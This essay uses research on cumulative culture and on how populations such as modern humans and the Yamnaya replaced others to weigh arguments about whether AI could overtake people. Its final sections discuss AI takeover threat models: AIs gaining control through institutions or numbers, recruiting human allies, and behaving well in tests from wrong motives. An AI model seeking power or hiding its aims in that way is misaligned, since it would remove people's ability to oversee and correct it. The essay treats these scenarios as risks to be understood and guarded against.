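Henrich's best example is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the solids from the liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the roots alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness. The remaining cyanide causes harm over years, so a cook who skipped the other steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. When cassava reached Africa without the full method, people ate poorly processed roots and developed goitre.

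People could develop the method without understanding cyanide. Suppose one family washes its cassava longer than the neighbours do, perhaps because somebody misremembered the recipe. The family is a little healthier and raises more children. Neighbours see that it is doing well and copy many of its habits, including the washing, without knowing which habit matters. Their children learn the longer washing, and another accident can improve on it. Most mistakes make a recipe worse, but fewer people copy the families that make them. Henrich told Patel that this process can pick up even tiny advantages, though one might take a thousand years to spread.

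People who inherit such methods often can't explain them. Researchers who asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania about their bows found that the hunters understood some of the mechanics from use, but had never tried other materials and couldn't say what would happen if they did. People in such societies typically say it is their custom when asked why they do things a certain way.

Many animals learn from one another without developing cumulative culture, in which knowledge and skills grow over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. The anthropologist Robert Boyd gave Walker an example in *How Ice Age Climate Chaos Made Humans Cultural Animals*. In a colony of macaques near Zurich, one monkey learned to drag fallen crab apples into the cage with a stick. The other monkeys became very interested in sticks, but none of them worked out how to use one. Cumulative culture requires learners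 to copy the details of a technique, because only then can somebody improve on it, for example by turning the stick into a rake.

Cumulative culture is also hard to get started. A bigger brain uses a lot of energy, and one built for learning from others is wasted if the others know nothing useful. Henrich thinks our ancestors got past this because they already had capable hands, lived in large groups for protection against predators, and faced a climate that changed too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough that parents' knowledge was still useful. This explanation is plausible, but we can't rerun human evolution to test it.

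### Testing children against apes

If Henrich is right, humans should stand out from other apes mainly at learning from others, even before they start school. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. All did the same 16 tasks over several days. In the physical tasks, they had to keep track of a hidden reward as it moved, compare quantities, or reach something with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to follow a person's gaze, work out what someone was trying to do, or solve a puzzle after watching a demonstration.

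| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading others' goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

About two-thirds of the gap between children's and chimpanzees' social scores comes from social learning, which the team measured with three trials per participant. That is a narrow basis for the overall score, but the difference in social learning was very large, with children scoring 86 percent and chimpanzees 10 percent, and Henrich's theory depends most on the ability to copy.

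Although children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks on average, children did better on three of the four causality tasks. The average came out even because chimpanzees were much better with the stick (74 percent against 23). Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that such studies compare upbringings as much as species. The children had spent their lives among adults who point at things and hand them over, while most captive apes have had far less of this. The apes also took their tests in cages and were between 3 and 21 years old. In an earlier study of pointing, the two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children.

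The testers were human too, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that this mattered, and that the children were shyer in the tests than the apes were. This reasonably answers the worry about testers but does little to address the one about upbringing. The study shows that German toddlers learn from people far better than sanctuary apes do, but not how much of the difference is inborn.

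### Tasmania and the collective brain

Henrich calls a population a collective brain, because its size and connections determine how much know-how it can create and keep. His most famous case is Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas turned it into an island between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich writes in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

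Some of the missing tools had once existed on the island. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 500 years later. People may also have stopped making fitted warm clothing, since some of the bone tools were probably used to make it. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, although one researcher argues that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals.

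In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, because a finished net doesn't reveal everything its maker knew. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of them becomes the next generation's model. Average skill changes each generation by

Δ*z* = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *a* is the average loss in copying, *b* is the spread of results and *N* is the number of learners. (The 0.577 is a constant that comes from the curve Henrich chose for the results.) With more learners, there is a better chance that someone will beat the old master. Skill declines if the population is smaller than

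*N*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

This threshold is about 620 people for a fairly simple skill, with *a*/*b* = 7, and about 4,550 for a harder one, with *a*/*b* = 9. Tasmania had roughly 4,000 people, so the simple skill would keep improving there while the harder one declined by about an eighth of *b* per generation. With ten times as many learners, the harder skill would improve by more than 2*b* per generation. This could explain why Tasmanians made slightly better stone tools during the period when they lost bone ones. But nobody has measured *a*/*b* for any real Tasmanian skill, and it is easy to pick values that fit.

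The Tasmanians had fire when Europeans met them. The Bay of Fires on the east coast got its name in 1773 from the fires that the British captain Tobias Furneaux saw along the shore. Reich repeated a popular exaggeration when he told Patel that the Tasmanians once had fire and then forgot it. Researchers disagree about whether they could light a new fire or only carried burning sticks from place to place. In 2002 the botanist Beth Gott reviewed the evidence and argued that it doesn't show they had lost the ability to light one. Henrich doesn't include fire in his list of losses.

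Critics have also attacked the model itself. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanians had the tools their way of life required. He found that the length of the growing season and the number of times people moved camp predicted how complex foragers' tools were. This would explain a small toolkit fairly well, but it explains less well why Tasmanians gave up warm clothes on a cold island.

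In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged the assumption that people copy whoever is most skilled. They argued that if everyone copies their parents or the majority instead, population size stops affecting how complex tools become. They also cited several studies that found no link between a population's size and the complexity of its tools.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people copy both their parents and the best person. If learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, *p* multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, which slows change but leaves the threshold the same unless *p* is zero. They add that the relevant population is everyone who shares knowledge, so a census of one group undercounts it if the group is in regular contact with its neighbours. This point is fair,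 but until someone measures the contacts, the theory's defenders can use it to explain away almost any awkward result.

Experiments avoid that problem, because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues showed players of a computer game how to make an arrowhead, which was fairly easy, and a fishing net, which was harder. The players then worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could copy one another. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and to improve on them. An earlier experiment with paper aeroplanes had found no benefit from larger groups, perhaps because one person can work out a decent design alone. On balance the mechanism looks real, but it is much less certain that it explains Tasmania. Henrich and colleagues say that little in the theory depends on that case.

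### Applying the theory to the Neanderthals

Henrich told Patel that the people who replaced the Neanderthals may have been individually worse at solving problems, since Neanderthals had larger brains. The newcomers' advantage would have been a bigger network of people. He compared them to the Inuit, who spread from northern Alaska to Greenland and replaced the Dorset people. The Inuit had bows, dog sleds, whaling boats and customs that kept distant groups in touch. Henrich thinks the Dorset probably once had better technology but lost it as they spread out and their languages drifted apart.

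The early modern humans at Ranis and Zlatý kůň fit this well. They presumably had much the same brains as the people who later took over Europe, but their population was tiny and died out. That is a problem for the view that individual intelligence decided the outcome. It supports Henrich only weakly, though, because tiny populations can also die out through bad luck or a shortage of mates. He also describes the Neanderthals as living in very small groups, which fits the inbred ones in Siberia better than the late ones in Belgium and France. Asked what the newcomers had that the Neanderthals lacked, Henrich said that "we definitely don't know exactly what it was."

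### Harari and shared fictions

The historian Yuval Noah Harari also thinks that coordination explains human dominance, but he emphasizes shared belief rather than know-how. In *Sapiens* (2011) he argues that personal acquaintance can hold together at most about 150 people. Larger groups need a story that everyone accepts, for instance about a god, a nation or a company. Two strangers can trade because both believe in money. Harari thinks that a Neanderthal would probably have beaten a modern human in a fight, but that Neanderthals could not have cooperated in the hundreds.

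Henrich gives belief a role too. He told Patel that moralizing gods may have helped people cooperate, and that when Australian foragers gathered for long rituals, they also exchanged technology. In his account, though, such beliefs spread gradually because the groups that held them did well, and people can benefit from a good bow whatever they believe. Harari's account, by contrast, starts with a sudden change in how people thought, about 70,000 years ago, which he suggests came from a chance mutation. Henrich says ancient DNA shows no obvious large change of that kind.

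Harari's theory is weakest for the period that matters most here, when the Neanderthals disappeared. Beliefs leave few traces in the ground, and money, empires and companies all appeared tens of thousands of years later.

In *Nexus* (2024), Harari extends the theory to AI. Unlike a printing press, AI can invent stories and decide which ones to spread, so he regards it as a new member of human networks rather than a tool. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would take over whatever is made of words, including law and religion, and asked whether countries would recognize AIs as legal persons. If he is right, an AI could gain power without being a genius, by being very good with words inside institutions that depend on them. But people would have to keep obeying those institutions once AIs ran them, and shared fictions stop working when enough people stop believing in them.

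### Patel and Henrich on societies of AIs

In March 2025 Patel suggested to Henrich that Henrich's theory makes AI more worrying, even though it gives less credit to raw intelligence. Like Yudkowsky, Patel expects AIs to be able to copy whole skills to one another. They could also share their internal states directly instead of putting thoughts into words, and their population could grow without any biological limit. If know-how depends on the number of minds and how well they are connected, AIs could form a collective brain far larger than humanity's, and Patel said that people would be like the isolated Tasmanians by comparison.

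Henrich said he had no strong opinions about this, but saw great potential for expanding the collective brain. He was unsure where new ideas would come from. Many innovations began as copying errors. Others came from chance meetings. Companies in Silicon Valley, for example, cite each other's patents more when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force people to try new things. Henrich worried that a very uniform system of AIs would have too few of these errors, chance meetings and shocks.

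His equation for Tasmania makes the worry about errors more precise. Perfect copying reduces *a* to zero, so the AIs never lose a skill, but it also reduces *b* to zero, so copying never improves a skill, however many AIs there are. Even when copies vary, adding learners helps only a little, because the gain per generation depends on the logarithm of *N*, so a thousand times as many learners adds only about 7*b*. But an AI generation might be very short, and AIs can also improve by running experiments, which the equation leaves out.

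Too much contact can also be a problem. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that a very tightly connected population may settle on the first decent solution and neglect one that would eventually have been better. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and then largely vanished for a century after Ford's Model T beat it on price and range.

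Patel responded to the worry about uniformity by suggesting that if a company like SpaceX consisted entirely of AIs, its owners could make a thousand copies of it, try different cultures and keep whichever worked best. Henrich replied that a culture that works now may not work in a decade, but agreed that keeping many variants would solve this. Henrich's objections are therefore mostly advice on how to run a society of AIs, which developers could follow.

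Henrich agreed with Patel that his work makes a single, hugely powerful superintelligence less likely. Patel pointed out that individual ability must still set some limit, because no amount of shared learning would get ants to the moon. Henrich accepted that chimpanzees would need genetic changes as well as culture before they could do science.

### Groups of AI agents as collective brains

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further than Henrich. They think the next leap in intelligence will come from billions of humans and AIs working together, and that the idea of one giant mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". As part of their evidence, they report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before answering, each simulate internal debates between different points of view. The developers hadn't trained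 the models to do this, and encouraging the debates made them more accurate.

This shows that argument helps reasoning, but it is poor evidence that powerful AI has to be a society. One model produces all the voices in these debates, so a single mind can apparently get some of the benefits of a group.

Evans and colleagues also want to make AI safe through institutions in which AIs have fixed roles and check one another, as the judge, attorneys and jury do in a court. This could catch many errors, but AIs with similar training may miss the same ones. Human institutions have also mostly served their own members rather than other species, such as gorillas.

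Other researchers have begun to test whether groups of AI agents can build up a culture. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents no memory between turns, only messages and a shared store of text that kept decaying. The agents cooperated without being told to, found ways to manage the store and wrote increasingly complex stories. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented new languages and passed some of them on to newcomers. Some of these newcomers couldn't have constructed the languages alone, so this is closer to cumulative culture in Henrich's sense. But all these agents run on language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so none of them had to solve the start-up problem that our ancestors faced.

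The results of *TerraLingua* (2026) bear most directly on Patel's picture of unlimited copies. To develop cumulative culture, its simulated societies needed pressure from their environment, limits on what each agent could process, and shared artifacts to build on. Scale or intelligence alone was not enough. Without the right combination, the societies collapsed or stopped making progress.

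## Where the two views part, and whether the precedent carries over to AI

### Did the winners have better brains?

If individual intelligence decided the outcome, modern human brains presumably improved at some point before the great expansion. They didn't get bigger than Neanderthal brains, but archaeologists see change speed up between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, with beads, drawings and new kinds of tools. Some researchers have suggested that one or a few mutations in brain genes triggered this.

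Such a mutation should have left a trace in the DNA of living people. Carriers of a very useful gene variant have more children, so the variant spreads until nearly everyone has it, which geneticists call a selective sweep. Nearly everyone then inherits that stretch of DNA from the same recent ancestor. Mallick, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The Simons Genome Diversity Project*, looked for this pattern in 300 genomes from 142 populations. At each place in the genome, they estimated how long ago pairs of copies had shared an ancestor. After a sweep just before 50,000 years ago, the great majority of pairs should share an ancestor within the last 100,000 years, but the highest proportion they found anywhere was 68 percent. They also searched for places where the KhoeSan of southern Africa closely resemble other living people while both differ sharply from Neanderthals and Denisovans, and found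 no strong candidate.

Another problem with a single late mutation is that it would have had to spread between populations that were already mostly separate. By the same study's estimate, the ancestors of the KhoeSan and of people outside Africa had largely separated by about 131,000 years ago, give or take some 45,000 years.

The scan could have missed something, because it had limited power and skipped parts of the genome that are hard to read. *Admixture has obscured signals of historical hard sweeps in humans* reports that later mixing between populations can also hide old sweeps, as it did among the ancestors of Europeans. That matters less here, because mixing can't dilute a variant that all the mixing groups carry.

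The more serious gap is that intelligence could have risen through many small genetic changes. Northern Europeans became taller than southern ones without any sweep, because many existing variants each became slightly more or less common. Mallick and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that the genetic changes would then have followed new ways of life rather than caused them. That is a good argument about which came first, but it leaves open whether modern humans had better brains by the time they met the Neanderthals.

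Farming also came very late if it depended on a mental leap. Reich told Patel in 2026 that almost everyone alive descends from a population of around 70,000 years ago. Its descendants took up farming independently in several parts of the world, but none did so before about 12,000 years ago. Their common ancestors presumably had the necessary abilities, yet their descendants didn't farm for another 40,000 to 60,000 years. The usual explanation is that the climate became exceptionally stable. Reich finds it hard to believe that our period stands out so much within the last two million years, but climate scientists assure him that it does.

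The best evidence for a biological difference concerns the throat. Methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, turns genes down, and researchers can reconstruct its patterns from ancient remains. David Gokhman, Liran Carmel and colleagues compared these patterns in Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans. As Reich described the work to Patel, roughly 1,000 regions had changed specifically in modern humans, and genes that shape the vocal tract were prominent among them. Doctors know what many of these genes do from children born with faulty copies, and those cases suggest that the changes helped give modern humans a throat that can produce a wide range of speech sounds.

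All living human groups share this throat, and they began to separate about 200,000 years ago, so the change is probably at least that old. The change alone can't explain why the expansion came more than 100,000 years later. Better speech would also help people share what they know, so even if the finding holds up, it supports the coordination explanation at least as well as the individual intelligence one.

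Reich has since proposed that Neanderthals inherited part of their culture from the same people as we did. Both groups made stone tools by the Levallois method, shaping a core so that a flake of the planned form comes off. Across most of the genome, Neanderthals are closer to Denisovans than to us. But their mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited only from mothers, and their Y chromosome, which is inherited only from fathers, are closer to ours. The standard explanation is that relatives of modern humans contributed about 5 percent of Neanderthal DNA between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. If the pieces of DNA that survived were random, the probability that both the mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome came from that 5 percent would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400.

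In Reich's alternative, a population somewhere around the Caucasus invented the new toolmaking and spread into Europe, having children with local archaic humans. By the time its descendants reached the far side of the continent, they were 95 percent local by ancestry but still made the tools. A custom of raising children in the mother's community would explain why the newcomers' mitochondrial DNA survived, and a similar custom on the father's side would explain the survival of their Y chromosome, but it is hard to explain both. Reich told Patel that the idea is "probably wrong", though he finds it more plausible than the standard model.

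If he is right, Neanderthals and modern humans started from the same tradition, and whatever led to their different fates came later. Know-how would also have passed into a population with mostly different genes, which fits Henrich's view. But Reich thinks useful genes might have spread along with the tools, so the idea doesn't rule out a biological advantage.

Henrich also claims that human brains have shrunk over roughly the last 10,000 years, as people came to rely more on what others know. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues reported a decline in brain size and dated it to about 3,000 years ago, but a year later Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the same data and found no decline.

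Reich's 2026 study with Ali Akbari seems to point the other way. It used DNA from about 16,000 ancient people in Europe and the Middle East to look for genetic variants that steadily became more common, or steadily rarer, in many places after allowing for migration. Variants that predict higher intelligence-test scores in white British people today became more common. Over 10,000 years, the predicted score rose by about one standard deviation, the distance from the average to the 84th percentile. Selection was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, with no sign of it since.

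Reich is cautious about what this measures, since nobody took tests or went to school for most of that time. The same variants also predict body weight, walking pace, household wealth and the age at which women have their first child. In Iceland, variants linked to longer schooling became rarer during the 20th century, but the decline disappears once researchers account for the age at first birth. Selection might therefore have favoured having fewer children and investing more in each. The genetic pattern is probably real, because variants that predict schooling in China show the same trend in ancient Europe, but it does not yet establish anything about intelligence.

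All this happened long after the Neanderthals had gone, so it can't explain their disappearance. But it shows that selection can shift many variants together within a few thousand years without a sweep, which makes such a shift more plausible for the period before 50,000 years ago. Geneticists would need African genomes from that period to check, but in 2024 Reich put the oldest DNA from sub-Saharan Africa at only about 15,000 years. They would also need to know what the variants do in the brain. Anneline Pinson and colleagues made a start in 2022, when they found that the modern version of one gene, TKTL1, produces more neurons in developing brain tissue than the Neanderthal version. Critics soon pointed out that a few living people carry the Neanderthal version.

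### Replacement among equals

Europe about 5,000 years ago is a cleaner test of whether one population can replace another without being smarter, because everyone involved was Homo sapiens. The Yamnaya, who herded animals on the steppe, the grassland north of the Black and Caspian Seas, spread as far west as Hungary and stopped where the grassland ended. Much of their ancestry then spread further through the Corded Ware people, who lived in the forests to the north and west and got about three-quarters of their DNA from the steppe. Reich thinks that Corded Ware men took in women from both Yamnaya and farming communities. If so, the Yamnaya's DNA spread across Europe through an encounter in which the Yamnaya themselves lost out.

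Around 4,500 years ago a later group, the Bell Beaker people, brought steppe ancestry to Britain, where farmers had just put up the last big stones of Stonehenge. Reich told Patel in 2024 that about 90 percent of the local population was gone within a century. In 2025, Iñigo Olalde and colleagues put the figure at 90 to 100 percent and traced the newcomers to the area around the lower Rhine and Meuse. In Iberia, newcomers contributed only about 40 percent of later ancestry, but local men's Y chromosomes almost disappeared.

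Patel writes in his introduction to that interview that the Yamnaya "killed off 90+% of (then) Europeans". The 90 percent figure is for Britain, which the Yamnaya never reached, and it measures ancestry rather than deaths.

We could infer more about the cause of the change if we knew how fast it happened. Suppose the newcomers started as 10 percent of Britain's population and ended as 90 percent. The ratio of newcomers to locals would have risen from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. For that to happen in a century, or about four generations, the ratio would have to triple every generation. A somewhat higher birth rate can't do that, so either locals died in large numbers or immigrants kept arriving. Over 500 years, the ratio would need to grow by only about 25 percent a generation. Thomas Booth and colleagues argued in 2021 that the change was more gradual. The earlier Britons often cremated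 their dead, which destroys DNA, so surviving locals may be missing from the genetic record.

Plague could have killed many of the locals. Researchers found the bacterium in 5 to 10 percent of about 100 people who lived on the steppe and in Europe around that time. The same kind of test detected plague in only about a quarter of known Black Death victims in London. If it missed the same proportion of the older cases, the true share was 20 to 40 percent. In 2024 Frederik Seersholm and colleagues found plague in 17 percent of 108 people from Scandinavia, most of them farmers buried shortly before steppe ancestry arrived. A year later, Martin Sikora and colleagues studied the remains of 1,313 ancient Eurasians and reported that diseases caught from animals peaked about 5,000 years ago.

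This makes plague a serious candidate on the continent. The case is weaker for Britain, where the oldest plague DNA that Pooja Swali and colleagues reported in 2023 is about 4,000 years old, which is several centuries too late. Nobody knows how deadly the early strains were, and steppe people caught them too.

The newcomers may have had other advantages, such as wagons, large herds or a habit of sending young men out on raids. Reich also suggested horses, but in 2024 Pablo Librado and colleagues dated widespread travel by horse to about 2200 BC, after most of these migrations. Genetics can show who left descendants but not why. Archaeologists have proposed explanations ranging from conquest to women preferring the newcomers, and Reich admitted that "we really don't know what was going on."

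Greater intelligence is an unlikely explanation. The steppe herders scored lower on Reich's genetic predictor of test scores than the farmers they partly replaced. Such predictors work badly across distant populations, so this isn't evidence that the farmers were more intelligent, but it doesn't suggest that the herders were either. Testing a series of well-dated burials from before, during and after the change for plague, and checking them for wounds, could settle much of what remains uncertain.

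The steppe migrations therefore make it likely that one population can replace another without being smarter. They provide little evidence about what happens when one side is much more intelligent, as a superintelligence might be compared with people.

### Is human power really intelligence?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts rejects the usual starting point of the warning about AI. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace says human-level intelligence by itself gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes," and she attributes Bob's power to what earlier people worked out and to the society that lets him use it.

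We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI's power would also depend on what people allow it to do, such as own property, sign contracts or run a company. If its earnings go to its owners, it has no obvious way to build up its own wealth.

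Grace concedes that AIs would probably be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating, so they might still come out ahead. Her argument is strongest against a single, slightly superhuman AI taking over quickly, and much weaker against millions of copies working together, the case that worried Patel.

In a brief reply on Twitter, Nate Soares pointed to ribosomes, the tiny machines in cells that build proteins from genetic instructions, as proof that some enormous powers are limited mainly by thinking. He seems to mean that an AI which understood such machinery well enough could design its own, and so gain physical abilities that no society had given it. Ribosomes do prove that matter can be organized this way, but evolution produced them through an immense number of trials, and the example doesn't show how many of those trials thinking could replace. The disagreement would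 narrow if AIs could design working molecular machines with very few experiments.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison between species. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and call it a normal technology, like electricity (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They think human power comes from technology and that people who use AI share in the power it adds, so the relevant contest is between an AI and people equipped with AI. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a long causal chain connects better AI to its effects on society, and both benefits and risks arise when people deploy it.

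They also doubt that AI could leave people far behind at most work. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates tasks by what limits human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so a faster machine wins easily, but he thinks most tasks aren't like chess. In writing the limit lies in the task itself, and in medical research it is missing knowledge, which someone has to collect.

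In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens replied that the comparison with people plus AI is true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. The question is whether the person still contributes anything. After losing to a computer in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a machine together could beat the machine alone. The blogger says the human had become useless to such teams by about 2013. She adds that AI has also overtaken people at predicting protein shapes and has begun to find new mathematical proofs, and that speed alone explains neither. AI has since settled much more famous mathematical problems.

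This reply is strong on ability but weaker on power. A chess engine that no longer needs human advice still plays only when someone starts it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on people keeping that kind of control as AI does more of the work, and businesses have a reason to give it up whenever waiting for a person costs them money. If AIs with the same permissions gained more control simply by becoming more capable, that would count heavily against their view. If control changed mainly when people granted new permissions, that would support their view and Grace's.

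### How AI differs from a rival species

Neanderthals did not design modern humans, whereas people choose how to train an AI, test it before release and can retrain it if they dislike the result. The closest biological parallel is the breeding of dogs from wolves. This influence over AI is the best reason to expect a different outcome, but training rewards what a system does, so good behaviour in tests can come from the wrong motives.

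Deliberate design also removes limits that held human intelligence back. Brains needed food, and evolution had to keep the immune system working at the same time. When Patel asked whether this left room for much greater intelligence, Reich said that selection could probably push almost any trait further, though other traits would suffer. AI developers can optimize directly for ability and supply as much energy as they can afford, so the eventual gap between AI and people could be far larger than any gap between two kinds of human.

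AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, while modern humans could live without Neanderthals. An AI that destroyed its suppliers would soon stop running. This protection lasts only until machines can do the work, just as farmers needed horses only until tractors could replace them. Even before then, an AI would need only some people. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and could not have taken the Aztec capital without tens of thousands of local allies. People are also coming to depend on AI, which makes switching it off more disruptive.

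Another problem is that the precedent is a single case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few trials, gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials. That is one half with no trials and two-thirds after one success in one trial. The choice of what counts as a trial matters more than the formula. Grace points out that elephants are far smarter than gnats and do not rule them, so if every such pair of species counts, intelligence rarely leads to control. If only species with cumulative culture count, humans are the only case.

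In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that even this case looks impressive mainly because humans are judging it. Homo sapiens has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens its own survival, while horseshoe crabs have lasted some 1,500 times as long. This is a good reason not to assume that intelligence is the best strategy in evolution. But it offers little reassurance about AI, because a species can wipe out others, as humans did the moa, long before its own strategy fails.

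Unlike the moa, people can see the possible rival coming and set terms while they are still stronger. AI companies could, for example, agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. One possible measure is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

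Such an agreement would have to bind every company that could build these systems, including those that would gain most by breaking it. And if Grace is right that power depends largely on access, a limit on predicting text would reduce only part of the danger. People would also need to agree on what AIs may own, run and decide before those permissions become too hard to take back.
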